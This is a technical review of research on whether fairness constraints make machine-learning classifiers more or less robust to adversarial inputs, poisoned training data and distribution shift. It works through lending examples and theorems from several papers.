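# Do fairness interventions make models more or less robust to attack and distribution shift?

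## What the question means and the terms it needs

A fairness intervention is a change to a machine-learning model, its training data or its decision rule that makes decisions or errors more equal across groups of people. Robustness is a looser term for how well a model performs when somebody tampers with its inputs, when its training data contain planted or faulty records, or when it makes predictions about people unlike those in its training data. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use models for decisions in which both properties matter, so a developer who adds a fairness intervention needs to know how it affects robustness. The answer depends a good deal on definitions, because researchers have at least four common measures of group fairness and use "robustness" for at least three different results.

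### A bank with two groups of applicants

Suppose a bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It trains a classifier on its past loans. The classifier is a program that takes facts about an applicant, such as income, debts and years in a job, and predicts one of two labels, "will repay" or "will default". Most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, roughly the estimated chance of repayment, and compare it with a decision threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the bank approves everyone who scores 0.5 or more. A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which law or policy forbids discrimination.

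The bank has 100 applicants from group A, of whom 60 would repay, and 50 from group B, of whom 20 would repay. A real lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, but we assume this bank does. The made-up counts below show what happens if the bank uses a threshold of 0.5 for everybody, and if it lowers the threshold for group B alone.

| | Group A at 0.5 | Group B at 0.5 | Group B at 0.4 | Group B at 0.35 |
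|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 54 of 60 | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Defaulters approved | 8 of 40 | 3 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Approval rate | 62% | 34% | 54% | 62% |
| True-positive rate | 90% | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Overall error rate | 14% | 18% | 22% | 26% |

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates across groups. With one threshold for everybody, the bank approves 62% of group A and 34% of group B, a fairness gap of 28 percentage points. Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among applicants who would repay (the true-positive rate). The bank approves 90% of them in group A and 70% in group B, a gap of 20 points. Equalized odds requires equal true-positive rates and also equal approval rates among applicants who would default (the false-positive rate), which are 20% in group A and 10% in group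 B. Papers differ on how to turn those two gaps into one number. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses the larger gap, 20 points here, while *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) adds the two. Accuracy parity requires equal overall error rates. The bank errs on 14% of applicants in group A (14 of 100) and 18% in group B (9 of 50), a gap of 4 points.

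Closing one gap between the groups can widen another. If the bank lowers group B's threshold to 0.4, repayers in both groups have a 90% chance of approval, so equal opportunity holds exactly. But the gap in overall error doubles from 4 points to 8, because the bank now lends to six more defaulters in group B. At 0.35, demographic parity holds, but the equal-opportunity gap is reversed, with repayers in group B now more likely to be approved than repayers in group A. Total errors among the 150 applicants rise from 23 at the original threshold to 25 at 0.4 and 27 at 0.35.

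An identity that Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, derive explains the pattern. Each group's approval rate is its true-positive rate times its share of repayers, plus its false-positive rate times its share of defaulters. Subtract group B's approval rate from group A's and the difference splits into three terms:

approval gap = 0.6 × (true-positive gap) + 0.4 × (false-positive gap) + (0.6 − 0.4) × (B's true-positive rate − B's false-positive rate)

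Here 0.6 and 0.4 are the shares of repayers in A and B, except that the 0.4 multiplying the false-positive gap is A's share of defaulters. At the common threshold, the terms are 12, 4 and 12 points, for a total of 28. The last term remains even when the bank achieves equalized odds, so demographic parity and equalized odds cannot both hold if the groups repay at different rates and the classifier has any predictive value.

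Equal repayment rates would not make the definitions interchangeable either. If half the people in each of two groups repay, a lender could approve only the repayers in one group and only the defaulters in the other. Both approval rates would be 50%, so demographic parity would hold exactly, but the equal-opportunity gap would be as large as possible. Rivas and Frank prove more generally that when demographic parity holds exactly, the equal-opportunity gap can take any value in either direction. Applying a result about one fairness constraint to another therefore requires a separate argument.

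All four definitions compare a few large groups. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, describe such constraints as easy to check but offering only weak guarantees. A second family of definitions is stricter.

A model is multiaccurate if its predictions are right on average in each of a large collection of groups, which may overlap. In lending, for example, the average predicted chance of repayment would have to match the actual repayment rate among women, among applicants under 30, and among women under 30.

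A model is multicalibrated if its predictions are also right at each score within every such group. When it gives women under 30 a 70% chance of repaying, about 70% of them repay, and the same holds for every other score and group.

Neither property requires equal treatment rates across groups. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B repay, an accurate score has to be higher on average in group A, so a bank that applies one threshold to everyone will usually have a demographic-parity gap.

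### Where a developer can intervene

The bank can intervene on the data before training. Reweighting gives each past record a weight that depends on its group and label, and training counts a mistake on that record in proportion to the weight. Under a common rule, the weighted repayment rate is the same in both groups. Of the bank's 150 applicants, 80 (53%) repay, so the weights are set so that repayers hold 53% of the weight in each group. A repayer counts 0.89 times in group A and 1.33 times in group B, while a defaulter counts 1.17 times in group A and 0.78 times in group B. Reweighting does not guarantee that the finished model will close any particular gap, so the bank has to measure the gap after training.

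Other methods edit the features to weaken their link with group membership. According to *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026), such interventions change the decision boundary and the margins in ways that differ between groups. The decision boundary is the line, in the space of applicants' features, between those the model approves and those it refuses. An applicant's margin is the distance to that line. Changing the boundary and margins is the most direct way for fairness interventions to affect robustness, because an attacker who alters an application has to move it across the line.

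A developer can instead build the requirement into training. Blum and colleagues define the general problem as finding the classifier with the fewest errors among those for which some statistic, such as the true-positive rate, is equal in every group. In practice, many methods replace this strict condition with a penalty. Training then minimises the usual loss plus λ times the fairness gap, and a larger λ narrows the gap but lowers accuracy more. Rivas and Frank instead limit the squared difference between the groups' average scores and let training adjust λ, which rises for as long as the model exceeds the limit. A limit of 0.015, for example, lets the averages differ by about 12 points.

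Rivas and Frank's constraint applies to scores, though, rather than to the decisions people receive. If everyone in group A scored 0.52 and everyone in group B scored 0.48, the average scores would differ by only 0.04, but a cutoff of 0.5 would approve everyone in group A and no one in group B. Rivas and Frank accept that their budget guarantees nothing about approvals, and they measure the gap in approval rates separately.

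Finally, the bank can leave the model alone and adjust its thresholds, as in the table. This method takes the least work and needs no access to the training process. But it requires the bank to use each applicant's group when it decides, which the law may forbid.

A constraint imposed on training data is guaranteed to hold only on those data. Chang and colleagues limit their models' fairness gap on the training set, then measure the gap again on new records, where it may be larger.

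### Altered inputs, corrupted training data and distribution shift

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, within a fixed size limit, that an attacker chooses to make the model err. An applicant who inflates the weekly hours on a form, for example, changes the input but not the model. Robust error is the share of inputs that the model already misclassifies or would misclassify after some allowed perturbation. Boundary error is the part of robust error that comes from inputs the model classifies correctly until they are perturbed. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer perturbs the training inputs to fool the current model, updates the model on them, and repeats.

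How realistic such an attack is depends on which inputs the attacker can change. Rivas and Frank allow changes to six numeric fields in census records, including age, working hours and a statistical sampling weight, and hold all categorical fields, such as occupation, fixed. A real loan applicant could not change a sampling weight. Rivas and Frank present the set-up as a controlled study of mechanism, and it is best read that way.

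In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples to harm the resulting model. Chang and colleagues distinguish an attacker who can only choose which genuine records enter the training set from a stronger one who can also flip their labels. Theorists often work with malicious noise, in which an adversary may replace a randomly chosen fraction of the examples with anything. An attacker who poisons the data, unlike one who alters inputs to a trained model, can target the fairness constraint itself as well as the model's accuracy, because the learner computes each group's rates from the tainted records.

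Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, and it can happen without an attacker. Chen and colleagues define two standard kinds. In covariate shift, the mix of applicants changes, but people with the same features in the same group remain as likely to repay as before, as when the bank opens a branch in a poorer town. In label shift, the share of applicants who repay changes, but the mix of features among repayers and among defaulters stays the same, as might happen early in a recession. Subpopulation shift changes the proportions of the groups. If half the bank's applicants came from group B instead of a third, and nothing else changed, its overall error at the common threshold would rise from 15.3% to 16%, but none of the fairness gaps in the table would change. Chen and colleagues prove that, for their fairness measures, the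 gap cannot change unless the distribution changes within at least one group.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), draws similar distinctions. It sorts attacks partly by the stage of a system's life at which they happen, with altered inputs listed under evasion and corrupted training data under poisoning. It leaves out failures that involve no adversary, so it does not cover ordinary distribution shift. The categories overlap somewhat. Blum and colleagues count careless data collection, misreporting and drift over time among the sources of the corruption they study, so their adversary is partly a worst-case model of corruption that no attacker caused.

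### Level, drop and fairness gap

Papers use "robustness" for three different measures of how a model performs under attack or distribution shift: its accuracy under that stress, the drop from its unstressed accuracy, and whether its fairness gap stays closed. These measures can rank the same two models differently, so a model trained with a fairness constraint can be more robust than an unconstrained one by one measure and less robust by another.

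Rivas and Frank used the Adult Income data, 45,222 US census records from which a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with men and women as the two groups. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, in three ways and attacked each version by shifting the six numeric fields by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Accuracy below means balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on everyone else. The gap is the demographic-parity gap in percentage points. All figures are averages over three random splits of the data.

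| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Drop | Gap, no attack | Gap under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.45% | 64.12% | 12.33 | 18.95 | 23.85 |
| Adversarial | 74.02% | 71.88% | 2.14 | 18.48 | 19.18 |
| Adversarial with fairness constraint | 69.14% | 67.30% | 1.84 | 9.13 | 9.17 |

Of the two versions that had adversarial training, the constrained model is less accurate under attack by more than four and a half points, so it is less robust if robustness means the level of accuracy under attack. But its accuracy drops by 1.84 points, compared with 2.14 for the other version, which makes it more robust if robustness means a smaller drop. Its fairness gap is also about half as large and hardly changes under attack. A paper on this one experiment could present any of these results as its main finding.

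The difference in drop is 0.3 points, about as large as the variation between splits. The loss in level and the narrowing of the gap are both far larger than this variation. For a small neural network in the same study, the drops were nearly equal, at 3.23 and 3.33 points. Both models in the comparison had adversarial training, so it shows the effect of adding a constraint to a model already hardened against attack. Rivas and Frank did not test adding a constraint to ordinary training.

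A small drop means little by itself. If a bank's classifier refuses every applicant, no attacker can change its decisions. Its drop is zero, and so are its demographic-parity and equalized-odds gaps, because it treats everybody identically. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss. Any intervention that pushes a model partway towards constant answers will tend to reduce both the drop and the gaps, and only the level of accuracy will show that this has happened.

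Formal definitions of robustness differ in whether they measure the level of performance or the drop in it. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, robustness is the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", which is closest to a small drop. Robust error measures the level, and boundary error is nearer to the drop. Blum and colleagues also measure a loss, but their baseline is unusual. They compare the classifier learned from corrupted data with the best classifier that satisfies the fairness constraint on clean data. If the best unconstrained model errs on 15% of applicants, the best fair one on 17%, and the fair one learned from poisoned data on 20%, the loss by their definition is 3 points. A bank deciding whether to adopt the constraint would measure from the unconstrained model and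 count 5 points.

Chen and colleagues ask only about the gap, meaning how unfair a model that is fair on one population can become on another. The answer again depends on the choice of fairness definition. Suppose the bank uses the threshold of 0.4 for group B, so that equal opportunity holds, and a recession cuts the number of repayers in group B from 20 in 50 to 10 in 50. If this is pure label shift, the bank still approves 90% of group B's repayers (9 people) and 30% of its defaulters (12 people). Equal opportunity still holds, but the approval rate in group B has fallen from 54% to 42%, and the demographic-parity gap has grown from 8 percentage points to 20.

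### The assumption that good properties reinforce one another

Fairness and robustness usually appear together on lists of what makes AI trustworthy, but work on fairness could either help or hurt robustness. It could help because a model may rely on a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. This reliance can disadvantage one group and also cause errors where the correlation no longer holds, so removing it can improve both properties. Fairness work could hurt robustness because a fairness constraint rules out some classifiers, possibly including the most accurate or the hardest to attack, and could give an adversary another target.

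Hardly anyone claims outright that fairness and robustness reinforce each other. The closest is a 2020 finding by Adragna and colleagues, which *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports as a mutually beneficial relationship between the two in the case they examined, but one use case is weak support for a general rule. *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* (2025) makes the milder claim that trade-offs are often unavoidable but some goals can reinforce each other. It gives examples of explainability helping fairness and privacy helping robustness, but none of fairness helping robustness.

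*Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness* (2023) takes the opposite view, concluding that trade-offs between fairness and robustness are inevitable because methods for improving fairness usually change a model's performance a good deal. "Inevitable" is a strong word for an empirical result, and the robustness measures behind it include resistance to membership inference, an attack that reveals whether a given person's record was in the training data, which most people would consider a privacy issue. The survey *Trustworthy AI* (2021) uses robustness and fairness as an example of conflict, but its evidence is that adversarial training made performance less equal across groups. Whether a fairness constraint harms robustness is a separate question. Rivas and Frank add that in much of the image-recognition work on "fair" adversarial training, the groups are the classes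 being predicted, such as cats and trucks, rather than groups of people. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness* (2021) holds that it is not obvious how these criteria relate, which seems the right place to start.

The assumption is more likely to appear in policy documents. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, calls for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. The expert group describes its seven requirements, which include technical robustness and fairness, as supporting each other. But under the heading of accountability, it also accepts that tensions between them may force trade-offs, and it asks developers to reason about these openly and document them.

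NIST warns in its framework, which it is now revising, that dealing with each characteristic separately will not make a system trustworthy, because "tradeoffs are usually involved". It describes only transparency, explainability and interpretability as supporting one another. It names tensions between accuracy and robustness, privacy and interpretability, and accuracy and interpretability, but not between fairness and robustness. It also notes that privacy protections can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, with effects on fairness. Vassilev, in slides for a NIST presentation, goes further and calls it impossible to maximise all the attributes at once, giving as examples the tradeoffs between accuracy and adversarial robustness and between explainability and adversarial robustness.

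## Proofs about altered inputs: how equalising errors moves the decision boundary

The simplest mathematical argument that fairness harms robustness uses a model with one feature and one threshold. *On the Effects of Fairness to Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tran, Zhu and colleagues, IJCAI 2024) proves that in this model the threshold that equalises two error rates is easier to attack than the most accurate one. Readers can check the result with a table of the normal distribution, and doing so shows which assumptions it depends on.

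### Two bell curves and one threshold

Suppose the bank sees a single number summarising each applicant's finances. Defaulters' numbers follow a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, while repayers' numbers follow one with mean +1 and a larger standard deviation, K. Half of all applicants would repay. The bank approves everyone whose number is above some threshold, and an attacker can shift any applicant's number by up to ε in either direction.

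The two protected groups in this model are the two classes, defaulters and repayers, so accuracy parity requires the share of defaulters the bank approves to equal the share of repayers it refuses. Banks would not consider this fair, a problem discussed below.

Tran and colleagues compare three thresholds. The fair threshold makes the two error rates equal. The area in the tail of a bell curve depends only on how many standard deviations from the mean the tail starts, so the fair threshold must be the same number of standard deviations above the defaulters' mean as below the repayers' mean.

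The accurate threshold, which minimises total error, is the point between the two means where the curves have equal height. An applicant just below it is more likely to default than to repay, and an applicant just above it is more likely to repay.

The robust threshold minimises robust error. The attacker can push every defaulter up by ε and every repayer down by ε, so the bank in effect faces the same two curves with each mean moved ε towards the centre. The robust threshold is where the shifted curves cross.

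fair threshold = (1 − K) / (1 + K)

accurate threshold = −1 + [K√(4 + 2(K² − 1) ln K) − 2] / (K² − 1)

robust threshold = −1 + ε + [K√((2 − 2ε)² + 2(K² − 1) ln K) − (2 − 2ε)] / (K² − 1)

Under the ordering theorem, the fair threshold is lowest, the accurate one is in the middle and the robust one is highest. The theorem requires ε ≤ 1 and 1 < K ≤ min(e^((2 − 2ε)²/2), 2/ε − 1), which keeps all three thresholds between the two means. It follows that robust error is highest at the fair threshold and lowest at the robust one. Boundary error is ordered the same way if also ε ≤ 0.5 and K + 1/K ≤ 2/ε − 2.

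The order arises because repayers are spread out, so many of them fall below any sensible threshold. The most accurate policy refuses those repayers along with nearly all the defaulters. To equalise the error rates, the bank has to lower the threshold into the middle of the defaulters, where applicants are densely packed and a small shift moves many of them across it.

### The case K = 5 with perturbations of 0.1

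With K = 5, the fair threshold is −4/6, or −0.67. For the accurate threshold, ln 5 is 1.609, so the square root is √(4 + 48 × 1.609) = 9.014, and the formula gives −1 + (45.07 − 2)/24 = 0.79. For the robust threshold, the square root is √(3.24 + 77.25) = 8.972, and the formula gives −0.9 + (44.86 − 1.8)/24 = 0.89.

The boundary error at the fair threshold comes from two strips of applicants. Defaulters between −0.767 and −0.667 are correctly refused unless someone moves them up by 0.1. They lie 0.233 to 0.333 standard deviations above their mean and make up 63.056% − 59.225% = 3.83% of defaulters. Repayers between −0.667 and −0.567 lie 0.333 to 0.313 standard deviations below their mean and make up 37.701% − 36.944% = 0.76% of repayers. The average is 2.29%. At the accurate threshold, the same calculation gives 0.87% of defaulters and 0.80% of repayers, an average of 0.83%.

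| | Fair | Accurate | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | −0.67 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Defaulters approved | 36.9% | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| Repayers refused | 36.9% | 48.4% | 49.2% |
| Overall error, no attack | 36.94% | 26.00% | 26.03% |
| Boundary error | 2.29% | 0.83% | 0.76% |
| Robust error | 39.24% | 26.83% | 26.80% |
| Average distance to threshold | 2.53 | 2.91 | 2.95 |

So equalising errors nearly triples the damage an attacker can add, but this is a small part of the total increase in error. Robust error is 12.4 percentage points higher at the fair threshold than at the accurate one, and 10.9 of those points are mistakes the bank makes with no attacker present, which is the familiar loss of accuracy from imposing fairness. Greater vulnerability to attack adds the other 1.5 points, all among defaulters. Repayers are very slightly safer from attack at the fair threshold.

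The example also only just satisfies the theorem's conditions, since e^1.62 is 5.05. Tran and colleagues also illustrate their result with K = 10, but with these means the conditions don't allow K above e², or 7.4, for any ε. The formulas still give the same order at K = 10 (−0.82, 1.15 and 1.25), but the accurate threshold is above the repayers' mean, a case the proof does not cover.

### Distance to the boundary as an explanation

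Tran and colleagues explain the result using the average distance between applicants and the threshold. They prove that this average is largest for the robust threshold and smallest for the fair one, and that no threshold between the two means gives a smaller average than the fair one.

If half the applicants would repay, and the bank wrongly approves as many defaulters as it wrongly refuses repayers, then it approves half of all applicants. The fair threshold is therefore the median of the whole pool, which is the point with the smallest average distance to the applicants' scores. This argument holds even if the scores don't follow bell curves, but only if the classes are equally common and the protected groups are the classes.

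Average distance is an imperfect guide to vulnerability. In the example it falls by 13%, from 2.91 to 2.53, while boundary error rises by 175%. The average includes people too far from the threshold for a small perturbation to affect, and people the bank has already misclassified. For a small ε, boundary error is roughly ε times the density of applicants at the threshold, which is 0.226 at the fair threshold and 0.080 at the accurate one. Average distance is smallest when the threshold is at the median, but the median can fall in a sparse gap between two clusters, where an attacker can reach hardly anyone. The mechanism is therefore better described as fairness moving the boundary to where applicants are denser than as fairness shortening the average distance, and whether this happens depends on where applicants are concentrated.

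### Stronger penalties and the ramp loss

Tran and colleagues also prove a version for penalties. As the weight λ on the fairness gap grows, the threshold moves steadily down from the accurate to the fair position, and the average distance shrinks with it. The threshold reaches the fair position at λ = (K − 1)/(K + 1), and increasing λ further changes nothing. For smaller λ, the threshold is given by the formula for the accurate threshold with ln K replaced by ln(K(1 − λ)/(1 + λ)).

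For K = 5 the cut-off is 2/3. At half that weight, λ = 1/3, the threshold is 0.36. The gap between the two error rates has fallen from 45 points to 36, boundary error has risen from 0.83% to 1.24%, and the average distance is 2.73. A mild penalty thus has a mild cost. (The stated formula and cut-off are correct for a penalty on half the gap. With the penalty as the paper defines it, which adds up to the whole gap, every λ has double the effect and the cut-off is 1/3. The direction of the result is the same.)

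These theorems are about error counts, but training algorithms need a smooth loss to minimise, and the usual choices are unbounded. An applicant's margin is their distance from the threshold, positive if the bank's decision is correct and negative if it is wrong. Under the standard log loss, a mistake with margin −0.5 has a loss of 0.97 and a mistake with margin −10 has a loss of 10. Repayers have a long lower tail, so a few who fall far below the threshold account for most of the group's average loss. A fairness penalty that compares average losses will then push the threshold down a long way to reduce those few large losses.

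Tran and colleagues propose the ramp loss instead, min(1, max(0, 1 − margin)), which is at most 1 for any mistake, however far it is from the decision boundary. In the two-curve model with K = 5, the threshold that equalises the two groups' average log loss is about −1.5, below even the defaulters' mean. A bank using it would misclassify half of all applicants before any attack, and its error rates would still be unequal, because it would approve 70% of defaulters and refuse 31% of repayers. The threshold that equalises average ramp loss is about −0.33, which gives an overall error of 32%.

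The ramp loss removes an additional shift caused by the training method, but it cannot remove the conflict in the theorem. The fair threshold of −0.67 comes from counting errors, which is already a bounded loss because it counts each mistake as 1. In the same group's image experiments, fair classifiers trained with the ramp loss had lower boundary errors than those trained with the standard loss.

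### The result depends on unequal spread

The assumption that K exceeds 1 seems restrictive, although Tran and colleagues call their assumptions "non-restrictive". If the two curves have the same spread, all three thresholds are at zero, and the most accurate classifier is already both fair and robust. The conflict grows gradually as K rises above 1. At K = 1.1, equalising errors barely raises boundary error, from 2.52% to 2.53%. At K = 2, it raises boundary error from 1.9% to 2.5%.

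Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced the two-curve model in *To be Robust or to be Fair* to study the reverse effect, how training for robustness changes the classes' error rates. They proved that the most accurate linear classifier makes more errors on the widely spread class, that the most robust one makes even more errors on that class, and that the accurate classifier's two error rates are equal when K = 1. This fits the order of the thresholds above, because if moving towards robustness widens the gap between the classes' error rates, closing that gap means moving away from robustness.

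The gap in error rates can also arise because one class is more common than the other. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives both classes the same spread and varies how common each one is. When the classes are equally common, the accurate and robust classifiers each have the same error rate on both classes, so a fairness constraint has nothing to correct. When one class is more common, the accurate classifier makes more errors on the rarer class, and the paper proves that the robust classifier always has a wider gap. In one of its examples, the accurate classifier misclassifies under 0.1% of each class, while the robust classifier misclassifies half of the rarer one.

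The same thing happens in the bank's model. When K = 1 and defaulters outnumber repayers two to one, the fair threshold stays at 0, while the accurate threshold is 0.35 and the robust one is 0.39. Equalising errors raises boundary error from 2.3% to 2.5%. Real classes are seldom equally common and equally spread, so this kind of conflict is probably common when the groups are classes, though its size could range from negligible to large. Hu and colleagues find that class imbalance has quite different effects when the data have heavier tails than a bell curve, so even the direction of the effect may differ outside this family of models.

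### One feature and one cut-off

The restriction to one dimension matters less than it might seem. Xu and colleagues allow any number of features, but in their symmetrical set-up the accurate and robust classifiers weight the features identically and differ only in their cut-off, so the problem reduces to a single threshold. Hu and colleagues show that robustness can also change the weights when there is no such symmetry. Tran and colleagues state that an appendix extends their analysis to higher dimensions, and refer readers to the 2022 preprint for it.

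The restriction to a single cut-off has a larger effect. With unequal spreads, the accurate threshold is only the best single threshold, although Tran and colleagues describe it as the Bayes classifier, the one with the lowest possible error. Repayers with K = 5 are so spread out that they also outnumber defaulters below −2.96. A classifier that approves applicants below −2.96 as well as above 0.79 has an error of 16.5%, compared with 26.0% for the single threshold.

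If the bank can use two cut-offs, the most accurate way to equalise errors is to refuse only applicants between about −2.40 and 0.23. The error rate is then 19.0% in both classes, so fairness lowers accuracy by 2.5 percentage points instead of 10.9. Boundary error still rises, from 1.4% to 2.5%, so the conflict remains in a more flexible classifier. But much of the harm in the original example came from forcing a poorly suited classifier to be fair. Modern neural networks are much more flexible than either classifier.

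### Groups that differ from the label

The theorem's larger limitation is that it does not cover fairness as most people mean it. The bank in the previous section cared about groups A and B, each containing both repayers and defaulters. Equal error rates for A and B do not imply that the bank approves half of all applicants, so the fair threshold need not be the median. The proof that the fair threshold minimises average distance therefore no longer works.

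One also cannot simply substitute another fairness definition into the model. Because the model treats the classes as the groups, demographic parity would require the bank to approve defaulters and repayers at the same rate, and a classifier that does so has no predictive value.

The mathematics of demographic parity is different for real protected groups. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) shows that when the constraint is tight enough to matter, the most accurate fair classifier uses a separate threshold for each group. If the unconstrained classifier's gap is already within the permitted limit, the constraint changes nothing. When the constraint does matter, its effect on robustness depends on which way each threshold moves and how many people are near its new position.

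That effect can go in either direction. Take a group in which half the members would repay, and scores follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred at +1 for those who would repay and −1 for those who would not. The most accurate threshold is 0, which approves 50% of the group, and perturbations of 0.1 add 2.5 points of error. Suppose the bank approves 16% of another group and achieves demographic parity by cutting this group's approval rate to match. The threshold rises to 1.49, where fewer people are close to it, and this boundary error falls to 1.8 points. The constrained model is less vulnerable by that measure, but its ordinary error rises from 16% to 35%, mostly because it refuses people who would have repaid. If the bank instead raised the other group's approval rate, that group's threshold might move to where more people are close to it, which would make the model more vulnerable.

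There is a little evidence that this happens in practice. In Rivas and Frank's census experiment, which predicts income and compares men and women, adding a demographic-parity constraint to adversarial training slightly lowered the share of correct predictions that an attack could reverse. It fell from 2.37% to 1.94% for logistic regression and from 3.30% to 3.03% for the small neural network. These differences are small for only three runs, but if fairness always increased vulnerability, we would expect the share to rise.

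Some theory covers groups that differ from the label, but it mostly concerns another quantity. Chai and Wang (2023), in *To be Robust and to be Fair*, consider an attacker who wants to widen the demographic-parity gap by raising scores in the favoured group and lowering them in the other. An attacker who only wants errors lowers every repayer's score, so the two attacks match for repayers in the disadvantaged group and oppose each other for repayers in the favoured group. Chai and Wang prove bounds that link these cases, and conclude that hardening a model against either attack helps against the other.

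Chai and Wang's bounds include a term for how far apart similar members of the two groups are, so the guarantee is weak if the groups' features differ much. A lower upper bound on the damage also does not prove that the damage is lower. More importantly, their theorem is about whether a fairness gap stays closed under attack, and it is compatible with everything Tran and colleagues prove. Chai and Wang also warn that a fairness constraint alone does not necessarily make a model's fairness robust.

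### From the preprint to the conference paper

The 2022 preprint, *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, had a blunter title than the 2024 version, *On the Effects of Fairness to Adversarial Vulnerability*. In the preprint's abstract, the paper "shows the existence of a dichotomy" between fairness and robustness, and distance to the decision boundary is a key explainer. In the 2024 abstract, the paper "illustrates" the dichotomy, and distance is a key factor.

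The new title is closer to what the proof supports, but the 2024 conclusion still states without qualification that fairness increases vulnerability to adversarial examples. Elsewhere, the same version accurately limits its impossibility claim to "this classification task". Later authors have tended to drop that limit. For example, *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites the work as showing that fairness interventions can reduce the average distance to the boundary and so make models more vulnerable. The word "can" is right, but the summary omits that the groups in the proof were the labels.

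## Proofs about corrupted training data: which fairness constraints an adversary can exploit

An attacker who plants false records among a bank's past loans can damage the model trained on them, and the amount of damage depends heavily on the fairness constraint. Under demographic parity, the worst-case loss of accuracy is of the same order as with no constraint. Under equalized odds, false records amounting to 1% of the data can make the model no more accurate than deciding every loan by coin toss.

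### Malicious noise without a fairness constraint

Most of these proofs assume malicious noise, in which the adversary controls each training record with probability α. The adversary knows the population and the learning algorithm, while the bank cannot tell which records are false. The model is evaluated by its error on genuine applicants.

Suppose the bank has 10,000 records, of which 100 are false, so α is 1%. It is choosing between two rules that differ only in that one approves self-employed applicants and the other refuses them. The genuine records include 100 self-employed people, all of whom repaid. The adversary adds 100 self-employed people who defaulted. The bank would see the same data if the genuine self-employed people had all defaulted and the adversary had added the repayers, so it has to guess. A wrong guess adds 100 errors per 9,900 genuine applicants, which raises the error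 rate by 1.01 percentage points. In general, the increase is α/(1 − α).

A classic result by Kearns and Li shows that an adversary can't do much worse than this if one of the bank's candidate rules is perfect and the bank picks the rule with the fewest errors on its partly corrupted data. Without a fairness constraint, the bank can therefore keep its loss of accuracy proportional to the corrupted fraction.

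### Small groups are the weak point

When the adversary targets the fairness constraint, the damage depends on how far it can distort a group's rates. Blum and colleagues prove that corruption can move a group's measured approval rate by at most

α / ((1 − α)r + α)

where r is the group's share of the population. The formula comes from counting records. If the group makes up 5% of the population, about 495 of the 9,900 genuine records belong to it. The adversary can put all 100 false records in that group and give them features that the classifier approves. They are then 100 of the group's 595 records, and the measured rate can move by up to 16.8 percentage points. In a group that makes up half the population, they are 100 of 5,050 records, and the limit is 2.0 points.

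The rate moves by the full amount only if the classifier originally approved nobody in the group and approves the false records, or originally approved everybody and refuses them. If it approved half the group, the shift is half as large, 8.4 points. For true-positive rates, r is the share of the population who belong to the group and would repay. If 40% of the group, which is 5% of the population, would repay, r falls to 2% and the limit rises to 33.6 points.

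The corrupted data changes the bank's fairness measurements but not how a given classifier treats genuine applicants, so the bank can misjudge whether a classifier is fair.

### Two populations that produce the same data

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, prove that in some situations no learning algorithm can avoid the resulting harm, however much data it has. Their proof uses two populations that an adversary can make indistinguishable. With α at 1% and a group B that makes up 5% of applicants, the populations look like this:

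| Kind of applicant | Share | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | Group A, repays | Group A, repays |
| 2 | 4.5% | Group B, defaults | Group B, defaults |
| 3 | 0.5% | Group B, repays | Group A, defaults |
| 4 | 0.5% | Group A, defaults | Group B, repays |

The bank has two classifiers to choose from, both of which approve kind 1 and refuse kind 2. One also approves kind 3, which makes it perfect for the first population, and the other approves kind 4, which makes it perfect for the second. Choosing the wrong classifier adds 1.01% to the error rate and 10.6 points to the demographic-parity gap.

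The adversary writes false records of kinds 3 and 4, giving each the group and label it would have in the other population. It writes just enough of them to match the genuine ones, so both populations produce the same data. Any algorithm therefore has at least a 50% chance of choosing wrongly in one of the two populations.

In general, the adversary can force an excess error of α/(1 − α) and an excess parity gap of α/(2·P_A·P_B·(1 − α)), where P_A and P_B are the groups' shares. The excess error is no larger than it would be without a fairness constraint. At α = 1%, the excess gap is 2.0 points for two equal groups, and it grows as the smaller group shrinks. For equal opportunity, the excess gap depends on the share of people who are in the smaller group and would repay. If that share is 2%, the adversary can force an excess gap of 25 points at the same α.

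Konstantinov and Lampert also prove that the adversary can widen the gap without reducing accuracy. The learner then returns a classifier with the lowest possible error but an excess parity gap of at least α/(2·P_B), or 10 points in this example. A bank that monitored only its error rate would not detect the wider gap.

These theorems are about particular sets of classifiers. In the example above, even the right classifier has a parity gap of 89 points, so the adversary has made an already very unfair outcome worse. A bank that was free to refuse everybody could guarantee a zero gap by doing so.

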